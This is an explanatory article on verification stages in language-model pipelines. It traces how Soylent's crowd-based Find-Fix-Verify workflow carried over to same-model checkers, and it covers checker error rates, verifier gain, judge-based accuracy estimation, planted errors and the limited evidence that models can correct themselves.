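# Verification stages in language-model pipelines and the problem of self-checking

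## From crowd workers who vote on edits to model calls that check answers

A verification stage is a step in a pipeline that assesses the output of an earlier step before anyone relies on it. Many pipelines now run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In these pipelines, one request to a model usually produces an answer, a summary or some code, and a second request has a model check whether that result is correct. Developers add the second request because models make mistakes and another request costs little compared with a person's time. Often both requests go to the same model, which raises the question of how much a model's check on its own work is worth.

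Researchers used checking stages before they built pipelines from language models. Around 2010, they were paying people online small sums for small tasks, a practice called crowdsourcing. The results were unreliable enough that some researchers began paying one group of workers to check another. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) built such a system into Microsoft Word. A writer selected a passage, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, shortened it, proofread it or carried out another request.

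By publication, Bernstein and colleagues had worked with 8,809 workers across 2,256 tasks, and their rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of the results of open-ended work are poor. Some workers, whom they called Lazy Turkers, did too little. One was given an error-ridden school essay on *Of Mice and Men* and corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", the one word in the paragraph that a browser would have underlined. Others, whom they called Eager Beavers, did too much. One who was asked to reword a phrase replaced "dominant" with ten near-synonyms in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical. The team thought both types were trying to show the person paying them that they had done the job. Workers also introduced new errors, such as shortening the novel's title to *Of Mice* and describing the book as a movie. These errors accumulated when one worker's output became another's input.

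### One paragraph through Find-Fix-Verify

The team responded with a three-stage workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. When a writer wants to shorten a paragraph, ten workers in the Find stage each mark at least one stretch of text that could be shorter. The program keeps any stretch marked by at least 20% of the workers, or two of the ten. In the team's trial, the average paragraph yielded two such stretches.

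Each patch then goes to about five workers in the Fix stage. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the patch. They write shorter versions and also vote on whether the patch could be deleted. If they think so, an empty string is added to the candidate rewrites.

In the Verify stage, five new workers see all the candidate rewrites for a patch in random order, with colour and strikethrough marking the changes. Each must flag at least one rewrite with serious spelling, grammar or style problems, and at least one that significantly changes the sentence's meaning. The program deletes any rewrite that a majority has flagged. The writer then uses a slider in Word to choose how short the paragraph should be, based on the remaining rewrites. For proofreading, the workers vote for the best candidate instead, because Word offers a single default correction. In both cases,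 the program bars everyone who worked on the Fix stage from voting, so nobody can approve their own edit.

The team separated Find from Fix because a lazy worker who can choose which error to fix will pick the easiest and leave the hard ones in the text. They added Verify so that workers would also critique the proposed edits. In the 2015 reprint of the paper, which Kittur (2015) introduced, they described the proposers and critics as being in "productive tension". Shortening an average paragraph cost $1.41, of which $0.38 paid for the voting.

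To find out what the money bought, the team went through all 126 shortening suggestions from their trial and marked each as grammatical or not. Subtraction from their counts gives the whole picture:

| | Vote kept it | Vote removed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical suggestions | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Grammatical suggestions | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| All suggestions | 92 | 34 | 126 |

The voters caught about half of the bad suggestions but also threw out 15 good ones. The vote reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%, a smaller improvement than one might expect from such an elegant design. The voters were wrong in 33 of 126 cases, or 26%, which is close to the error rate of the workers they were checking. (The paper prints 137 as the divisor, apparently by mistake.)

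The count is probably a little unfair to the voters. It scores only grammar, but they also had to flag changes of meaning, and some of the 15 grammatical rewrites may have deserved rejection for that reason. The instruction also required every voter to flag something, even when all the candidates were fine. Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37 errors. Together, the voters and Word caught 24, including five that the voters had missed.

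The proofreading trial looked better. Across five texts containing 49 errors, the workers found 33 and the vote settled on a correct replacement for 29 of those, even though 28 of the 62 corrections on offer were themselves ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that crowd workers are much better at verifying than at writing. I would not lean on it too heavily — 

the same kind of worker, voting in the shortening trial, let half of the bad edits pass. The difference may lie in what the vote asked for. Picking a winner from several candidates works as long as one good candidate is on the list and most voters recognise it. Flagging requires the voters to notice every bad one.

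### The same stage as a model call

A *model call* is a single request to a language model, which takes in text and returns text. The input text is the *prompt*, which typically holds instructions and some material to work on. The *context* is everything the model has available while it produces its output: the prompt and any documents in it, earlier turns of the conversation, and the output so far. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the program making the calls copies it into the new context, so the pipeline's designer decides what information a checker has in each call.

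*AI Chains* (2022) introduced the concept of *chaining* language-model calls, so that the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Researchers soon noticed the resemblance to crowd work. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing*, Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues proposed treating models like crowd workers and borrowing crowdsourcing methods for getting good results at a bounded cost. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) used Find-Fix-Verify as its worked example and presented each of the three stages as a place where a model could help.

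In the vocabulary of model pipelines, the call that produces the answer is the *generator*, and whatever assesses that answer, be it another call, a program or a person, is the *checker*. When both calls go to one model, the second is a *same-model checker*. Checkers come in three kinds, and the shortened paragraph shows how they differ:

- A *judge* scores or compares. Its prompt might hold four rewrites of a sentence and ask which is best, or hold one and ask for a mark out of ten.
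- A *filter* accepts or rejects. Its prompt might hold the original sentence and one rewrite, and ask whether the meaning has changed, yes or no.
- A *critic* describes what is wrong. Its remarks usually go back to the generator, which then tries again.

Soylent's Verify stage already had a judge and a filter. The workers' vote for the best proofreading correction served as the judge, and their vote on shortening served as the filter. The stage had no critic, because voters did not have to explain their choices. Mechanical Novel, another crowd system, came closer to having one. Some workers suggested improvements to a short story, others carried them out, and votes decided which went forward.

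### What changed when models replaced the workers

Several groups tried replacing crowd workers with models. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had students replicate whole crowd pipelines with models. They found that success varied with the skills each sub-task needed and with how well the student understood what models can do. Three of the pipelines were versions of Find-Fix-Verify, and student ratings did not clearly show whether these shortened text better than one plain prompt.

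*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the checking steps. It surveys 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on chains of model calls. Steps that evaluate or improve earlier work were somewhat more common in the crowd papers. Some of the chaining papers reported better results when a model validated its own output, while others warned that models tend to agree with their previous outputs even when those are wrong.

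The team then rebuilt three crowd systems with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo: Soylent, Mechanical Novel, and Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a tree of categories. That model is now several generations old, and newer models may not have some of the weaknesses the team had to work around, but the workarounds are still instructive.

Their main lesson was to check one property at a time, which worked better than a check for "quality" that left open what to look for. Soylent had already split its check into grammar and meaning, but the list of properties had to change when a model replaced the crowd workers. The model's rewrites were mostly fluent, so the grammar check mattered less. However, the model sometimes returned a "shortened" passage that was no shorter, and prompting alone did not fix this, so the team added a length check. Because the model sometimes made phrases up, they also checked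 that the phrase marked for editing occurred in the text. Another check made sure that direct quotations stayed unchanged, an instruction the crowd workers had not needed.

Mechanical Novel also needed added checks. In the original, workers voted for the best suggestion. The model's suggestions were generic and repetitive, so the team added three checks before the vote: a suggestion must not overlap with earlier ones, must not already be in the story, and must be worded as a suggestion rather than as new story text. The checks increased variety, but only 57 of 100 suggestions passed in the sample that the team sorted by theme.

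Giving the checker the entire story when the check did not require it, or several earlier suggestions at once, also made the checks worse. The team therefore cut the context of each check to the minimum.

Where they could, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked answers with a few lines of ordinary code instead of the model. The length, quotation and phrase checks in the Soylent rebuild worked this way. In the Cascade rebuild, the model kept proposing categories that were too broad. More careful prompts did not help, but a program that deleted any category name containing "and", "or", a comma or a slash did. The team considered such programmatic checks the most reliable kind, though only some properties can be checked this way. No short program can determine whether a rewrite has changed the meaning of a sentence, and the team also found this the hardest check to get the model to do.

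That gap matters because the rebuilt Soylent edited whole sentences more often than the crowd had. On the five texts from the original trial, the crowd made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences, while the model pipeline made 12 and 36. Rewriting or deleting a whole sentence is presumably more likely to change the meaning than trimming a phrase, so a larger share of the generator's errors may have been the kind that the checker was worst at catching.

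The team developed its checks by trial and error, adjusting them after looking at intermediate outputs. It did not count how many bad outputs each check caught or how many good ones it rejected, though Bernstein and colleagues had done so for their voters. Its conclusion that models validate less reliably than crowd workers rests on this design experience and on a literature with mixed results. The model version was much faster. One run of the rebuilt Soylent took 127 model calls and 105 seconds on average, while the crowd version had needed between 158 and 362 workers per text and between 44 and 489 minutes per paragraph.

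### Four premises behind a separate check

The case for adding a checker, whether a crowd or a model supplies it, depends on four premises:

1. Checking the work is easier than producing it.
2. The checker is impartial about who wrote the work.
3. The checker's errors differ from the generator's.
4. The pipeline puts the checker's verdict to good use.

A failure of any one of them can spoil the result. If checking is as hard as producing, the verdicts will be about as unreliable as the work. A checker that favours its own writing will approve it too readily. A checker with the same blind spots as the generator will catch occasional slips but miss the generator's systematic mistakes. Even a sound verdict can be wasted. In the Mechanical Novel rebuild, a program discarded any edit more than one and a half times as long as the original text. This removed many richly descriptive passages and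 sometimes left no edit at all, so the story stayed as it was.

Soylent made its voters almost completely impartial by hiring different people to write the rewrites and to vote on them. The program excluded anyone who had written one of the rewrites under vote, so voters could not favor their own sentences.

It secured different errors only in part. Fresh readers do notice things that earlier readers have missed: a sentence in the Soylent paper itself contained a grammatical error that eight authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker all overlooked, and the crowd proofreader later found it. But people drawn from one pool also share gaps in their knowledge. In a passage by a student learning English, the workers did not know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was, so they could not tell that the writer meant the plural. More voters from the same pool would not necessarily have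 helped. Crowd workers' independence has also weakened since then, as *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study, 

made plain: its authors concluded that machines already produced a large part of the text that crowd workers were handing in. Two workers who consult the same model are no longer two independent readers.

The problem is worse with models. Repeated calls to one model can return different wordings, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that this randomness is a poor substitute for the variety among people. Even with differently worded prompts, their model kept producing the same few story ideas. Crowd systems could treat agreement among workers as a sign that an answer was right, but the researchers thought it was unclear how far the same applies to agreement among repeated calls to one model.

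The other two premises never depended on who did the checking. Whether checking is easier than producing depends on the task and on how the designer frames the check, as the gap between Soylent's two trials suggests. The program around the workers put their verdicts to good use through the majority rule, the several candidates for each patch, and the slider that left the final choice to the writer. A model pipeline can copy all of these features, but as long as one model both writes and checks, it cannot copy the rule that barred the people who wrote the edits from voting on them.

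## What it means for a checker to work: error rates, gain and how to estimate them

Soylent's voters judged 74% of the shortening edits correctly, but a program that approved every edit would have scored 71%, because most of the edits were grammatical. Measuring what the vote added requires separate counts of four outcomes: grammatical edits approved, grammatical edits rejected, ungrammatical edits approved and ungrammatical edits rejected.

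A checker that answers yes or no can accept a correct answer, accept a wrong one, reject a correct one or reject a wrong one. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
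| All answers | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 70 of 700, or 10%. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, 630 of 700, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 630 of 750, or 84%. People who use the pipeline's output care most about precision, since they see only the accepted answers.

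The term "false positive" means different things in different papers. Most papers on checking answers treat acceptance as the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong answer that passes. Papers on finding errors often treat a flag as the positive result, so a false positive is a correct answer that the checker flags.

### Why a checker's accuracy misleads

The checker in the table is right about 810 answers out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 81%. A stricter checker might accept only 70% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It would then accept 490 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 94% of the answers it accepts would be correct. But it would also reject 210 correct answers, and its accuracy would be only 76%. Accuracy gives the same weight to rejecting a correct answer as to accepting a wrong one, although the two errors are rarely equally bad.

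The distortion grows when one kind of answer is rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed more than 40% of the violations. A judge that never flags anything would score higher than both, at 92%.

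### Verifier gain

*Verifier gain* is precision minus the generator's own accuracy. In the example it is 84 minus 70, or 14 points. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in a study of 37 models and found that it tracked the actual improvement from resampling answers until a checker accepted one.

A little algebra shows what the gain depends on. Write *g* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. As in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted is *tg*, and the chance that the checker accepts it at all is *tg* + *f*(1 − *g*). Dividing one by the other gives the precision:

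precision = *tg* / (*tg* + *f*(1 − *g*))

Subtracting *g* and simplifying gives the gain:

gain = *g*(1 − *g*)(*t* − *f*) / (*tg* + *f*(1 − *g*))

The gain is positive exactly when *t* > *f*, meaning the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. A checker that passes both equally often produces no gain, however high its accuracy. Soylent's voters kept 83% of the grammatical edits and 49% of the ungrammatical ones, for a gain of about 10 points.

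If the false acceptance rate in the example rises from 40% to 71% and nothing else changes, the checker still passes 630 correct answers, but it passes 213 wrong ones instead of 120. About 75% of the accepted answers are then correct, and the gain shrinks to 5 points. A developer who tested this checker only on correct answers would notice no difference, because it still accepts 90% of them.

The gain also depends on how often the generator is wrong. The checker with 40% false acceptance would add 20 points to a generator that is right 40% of the time, but fewer than 3 points to one that is right 95% of the time. Gain is therefore useful for deciding whether a particular pipeline should have a filter, but it is a poor way to compare checkers tested on different generators.

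For that second job, Collot and colleagues recommend *t* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. (Their preferred "balanced accuracy" is the same number rescaled so that chance is 0.5.) *J* is 0.5 for the checker with 40% false acceptance and 0.19 for the one with 71%, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. When a judge compares two models, *J* is the fraction of the real difference in accuracy that appears in their acceptance rates. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 80%, the checker with 40% false acceptance accepts 75% and 80% of their answers, so a real difference of ten points looks like five, and with 71% false acceptance it looks like about two.

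Even *J* depends on the generator as well as the checker. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checkers with 15 generators and found that wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to detect. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which the checker can detect. A strong generator is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it. So a false acceptance rate measured on last year's generator may be too low for this year's.

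### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Many checkers return a score, such as a mark from 0 to 10, instead of a verdict, and the pipeline's designer chooses the threshold above which an answer passes. Raising the threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Each threshold therefore has its own true acceptance rate and false acceptance rate, and plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives the *ROC curve*.

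*AUROC* is the area under that curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it equivalently as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three correct answers score 9, 7 and 4, and two wrong ones score 6 and 4. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

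A yes/no checker also has an AUROC if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The AUROC is 0.75 for the checker with 40% false acceptance and about 0.6 for the one with 71%.

AUROC is limited because it covers every threshold, while a pipeline uses only one. A checker can rank most answers sensibly and still give its highest scores to a few polished wrong answers. Those errors hardly affect the AUROC, but they are a serious fault in a pipeline that keeps only the top-scoring candidate.

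Changing the checker's prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors that the researchers had planted in chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they detected 31% of the omissions. A prompt built around a list of error types raised this to 79%, and under both prompts the models flagged 20% of the flawless chains. A third prompt, aimed at omissions, raised detection to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the flawless chains. The second prompt made the models better at telling good chains from bad. The further rise to 90% looks more like the effect of a lower threshold for flagging chains, and *J* fell from 0.59 to 0.40.

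Critics involve the same choice, even though they return prose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write code reviews. Reviews that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

### Estimating a generator's accuracy from a judge's verdicts

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows which answers are correct. More often, a team has a judge's verdicts on a large set of answers and human labels for a small sample. The judge's acceptance rate can misstate the generator's accuracy. In the example, the generator's true accuracy is 70%, but the better checker accepts 75% of answers and the worse one accepts 84%.

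If the team knows the judge's two rates, it can undo the error. The acceptance rate *A* is *tg* + *f*(1 − *g*), and solving for *g* gives:

*g* = (*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the better checker this is (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.70, and for the worse one it is (0.843 − 0.71) / (0.90 − 0.71) = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges.

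In practice the team has to estimate *t* and *f* from its labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give this approximation for the variance of the corrected figure, where *n* is the number of answers the judge has marked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled set:

variance = [*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *g*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²

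Say the judge marks all 1,000 answers and the team estimates its rates from a separate set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The 95% intervals then come out roughly as follows:

| | 40% false acceptance | 71% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 75% ± 3 | 84% ± 2 |
| Corrected, with both rates known exactly | 70% ± 5 | 70% ± 12 |
| Corrected, with rates estimated from 200 labels | 70% ± 11 | 70% ± 28 |

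The raw rates have the narrowest intervals, but both intervals miss the true value. Correction fixes the bias, but it divides every uncertainty by *t* − *f*, which is only 0.19 for the worse checker. Having the judge mark more answers shrinks only the first term in the formula, so reducing the other two requires more human labels.

The judge may not be worth using here at all. If the team had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the generator and counted the correct ones, its estimate would have been accurate to within about 6 points, which is better than both corrected figures. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a better estimate than human labelling alone with the same number of labels, although stronger judges such as Claude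 Opus 4.6 came nearer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so.

Measuring the judge's rates once and reusing them saves labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new batch contains a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. But those rates can change with the generator, and Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing them can then produce large errors. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no shared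 pair could have been right for both. Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to more than 100 points.

Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to report the judge's two rates and *J* for each model, with intervals, and to state whether they have corrected their figures and whether the models they compare share one set of labels. Fiedler advises weakening the claim if *J* is low or differs much between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds limits on the judge's two rates into the estimate from the start.

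### How many human labels a judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference* is a different way to combine verdicts with labels. The team takes the judge's acceptance rate over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the labels, so at the best weighting it is never worse than using the labels alone. This version performed best in Fiedler's tests. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the rest, so a team cannot simply reuse an old set of labels.

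Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels any method of this kind can save. The limit depends on the judge's *agreement*, the share of answers on which its verdict matches the truth. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model under evaluation, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many answers the judge marks. The theorem assumes that truth and verdict are both yes or no and that the labelled answers are a random sample. It covers only methods that treat the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions it gets wrong.

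The proof uses the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, a judge can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, and under the theorem's condition ρ² cannot exceed one half. Intuitively, an unbiased method has to use human labels to measure the judge's mistakes, and if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, measuring them is not much easier than measuring the model's mistakes directly.

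Two is only an upper limit, and even a judge that doesn't meet the theorem's condition can fall well below it. The checker with 40% false acceptance agrees with the truth 81% of the time, compared with the generator's 70%, but its ρ² is only 0.28, so 200 labels would be as informative as 278 at best. With 71% false acceptance, they would be as informative as 212. Dorner and colleagues found the same on real benchmarks. On MMLU, another multiple-choice test, the factor passed two with yes/no verdicts only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it.

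A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. Dorner and colleagues show that, with prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Whether a checker that uses the same model can be that accurate depends on the first of the four premises. If checking an answer is as hard for the model as producing it, the checker has no such advantage and the factor-of-two limit applies.

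The same judge can still be useful as a filter, because the theorem concerns estimates of a model's average accuracy. The checker with 40% false acceptance saves few labels in making those estimates, but filtering with it still raises the share of correct answers by 14 points.

### Planted errors and the errors a generator really makes

To measure false acceptance, a tester needs wrong answers whose faults are already known. For many kinds of work, no such collection exists. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which tests judges of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, creates one by inserting known errors into valid reasoning. Planting errors is easy, and the tester knows exactly what the checker should find. However, a checker that finds planted errors may not find real ones.

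In one recent comparison the gap was large. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model insert contradictions into 257 published AI papers, which gave them 1,164 test cases. They ranked the contradictions by how close they were to the paper's main claims. Their reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the most serious ones when a catch by any of four reviews counted. They then tried it on papers that had been

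 withdrawn because of real errors. It found the stated error in 16% of them, or 26% if a similar complaint was enough.

Planting probably accounts for only part of that difference. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, while the designers built the system for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to grade reviews against. One blamed a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that doubted the proof of Lemma 9 still counted as a miss under the stricter rule. However, human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, which may have given the system a clue that real errors would not.

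The marking also needs a correction. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a review had caught the planted error, and in a trial o3 recognised only 87% of the genuine catches but almost never credited a false one. If those rates held throughout, the formula from the previous pages would turn a measured catch rate of 70% into about 80%. A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. Four reviews with many complaints each will catch more errors than one short review, but they will probably find fault with more sound passages too.

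Planted errors can be harder to detect than naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe than the naturally occurring ones in the team's other test set, and harder for people to spot. But the other set contained only bugs that a human reviewer had already caught, so it left out those that reviewers overlook. The method used to find naturally occurring errors limits how difficult a test set built from them can be.

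The difference between planted mistakes and a model's own matters for training as well as testing. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that teaching models to correct planted mistakes did not lead them to correct their own.

A more basic problem with using planted errors to test a same-model checker is that the generator did not make them. The mistakes that matter most for self-checking are those a model makes and then fails to recognise, and planted errors may not include any of these. If a checker is more lenient with its own work, testing it on other work can also make it look more accurate than it is. To measure false acceptance in self-checking, a tester has to collect the generator's own answers, establish independently which are wrong, and then show them to the checker.

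## When the same model can check its own answers

The first premise behind a separate check is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is true of Sudoku. A 4×4 grid must contain the digits 1 to 4 once in each row, each column and each 2×2 block. Filling one in can take several false starts, but checking a finished grid takes twelve short comparisons and a quick check that the original clues are unchanged. A checker that finds two 3s in the top row can reject the grid without knowing the solution.

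A recalled fact can't be checked against such rules. If a model answers that a basketball game in 2013 ended 98–91, the checker needs the actual score. When the same model does the checking, it has only the memory it used to generate the answer.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this contrast in practice in *Mind the Gap*. They had open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and mark every one, then measured how much accuracy rose when a program kept only the answers with high marks. They call this rise the *generation-verification gap*, which is much the same as verifier gain. On Sudoku, the larger models gained from marking their own answers. On most tests of factual recall, models gained nothing. Self-checking also requires a model that can carry out the check, and small models failed to gain even where checking should have been easier. Llama-2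 7B solved some school mathematics problems, but under nearly every method of marking, its own marks did not raise its accuracy.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model can sometimes recognise an answer that it cannot produce, so there is some hope that it can check facts it has recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm such a fact before they could supply it. When they were later trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

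Large commercial models show the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. But when checking scores, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. By the precision formula, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, compared with 50% without the check.

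A pipeline would probably not see that gain, because the wrong scores came from the researchers, and GPT 5.4's own mistakes should be harder for it to reject. A second test, on music charts, supports this. Models readily rejected claims that a random top-ten song held a certain chart position in a given week. They were worse at rejecting the song that had held that position a week earlier or later, which is the sort of mistake a model might make itself.

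Davidson and colleagues also retrained models on changed facts. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a model used as a checker could approve outdated claims. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or the overall accuracy of the checks, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

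In 2023 several groups reported that models could find and repair their own reasoning errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. In three separate calls, they prompted the model to answer a question, then to review its answer and report any problems, and then to answer again with the review included in the prompt. They repeated the last two steps for a second round.

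The earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the model's answer was right, the program ended the loop, and if it was wrong, the model tried again. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both with that answer key and without it, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The figures are percentages of correct answers:

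| | First answer | After up to two rounds, with the key | After two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key keeps the model from changing correct answers, so accuracy can only stay level or rise. Even random guessing would do well under this condition. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and a program that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, less than two points below what the model reached by reviewing its answers.

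Without the answer key, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and it did this badly. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than fixed a mistake. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

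Some of the smaller drops could be chance, since the team tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per set, and on 100 for HotpotQA. The wording of the review request also mattered. With the best of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo ended half a point below its first answers on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. So the stronger models did not always lose much accuracy, but their answers after five calls were no better than their answers after one.

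Huang and colleagues found two more ways in which earlier work had overstated the benefit of self-correction. The first was a weak initial prompt. In a writing task with required words, a published method had raised the score from 44 to 67 by spelling out the requirements only at the review stage. When the team put them into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. The second was comparing methods that used unequal numbers of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other's answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2% without any review.

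*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no major study in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone and from a fair starting point. Models can repair an answer when they get reliable feedback on what is wrong, but they struggle to produce such feedback on their own work. The survey concluded that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only for tasks whose answers are exceptionally easy to check.

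Kamoi and colleagues did find some such tasks. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers, and anyone can check a solution by working it out. Other tasks have answers that split into parts. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question about that person's birthplace. These checks still depend on the model's memory, but the model confirms one fact at a time, which Davidson and colleagues later found to be the easier operation.

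### CorrectBench and the price of a wrong correction

Results from a later benchmark, CorrectBench, are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied a range of published correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven tests and averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised accuracy by 1 to 22 points on all six tests for which the paper reports its results. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points when the model had no outside tools and raised it by 3 points when it did.

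The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they call for some caution. The average score before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA normally offers four options. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain a score that low. Perhaps the scoring did not recognise the form of some answers, which a second call can fix without finding any error of reasoning.

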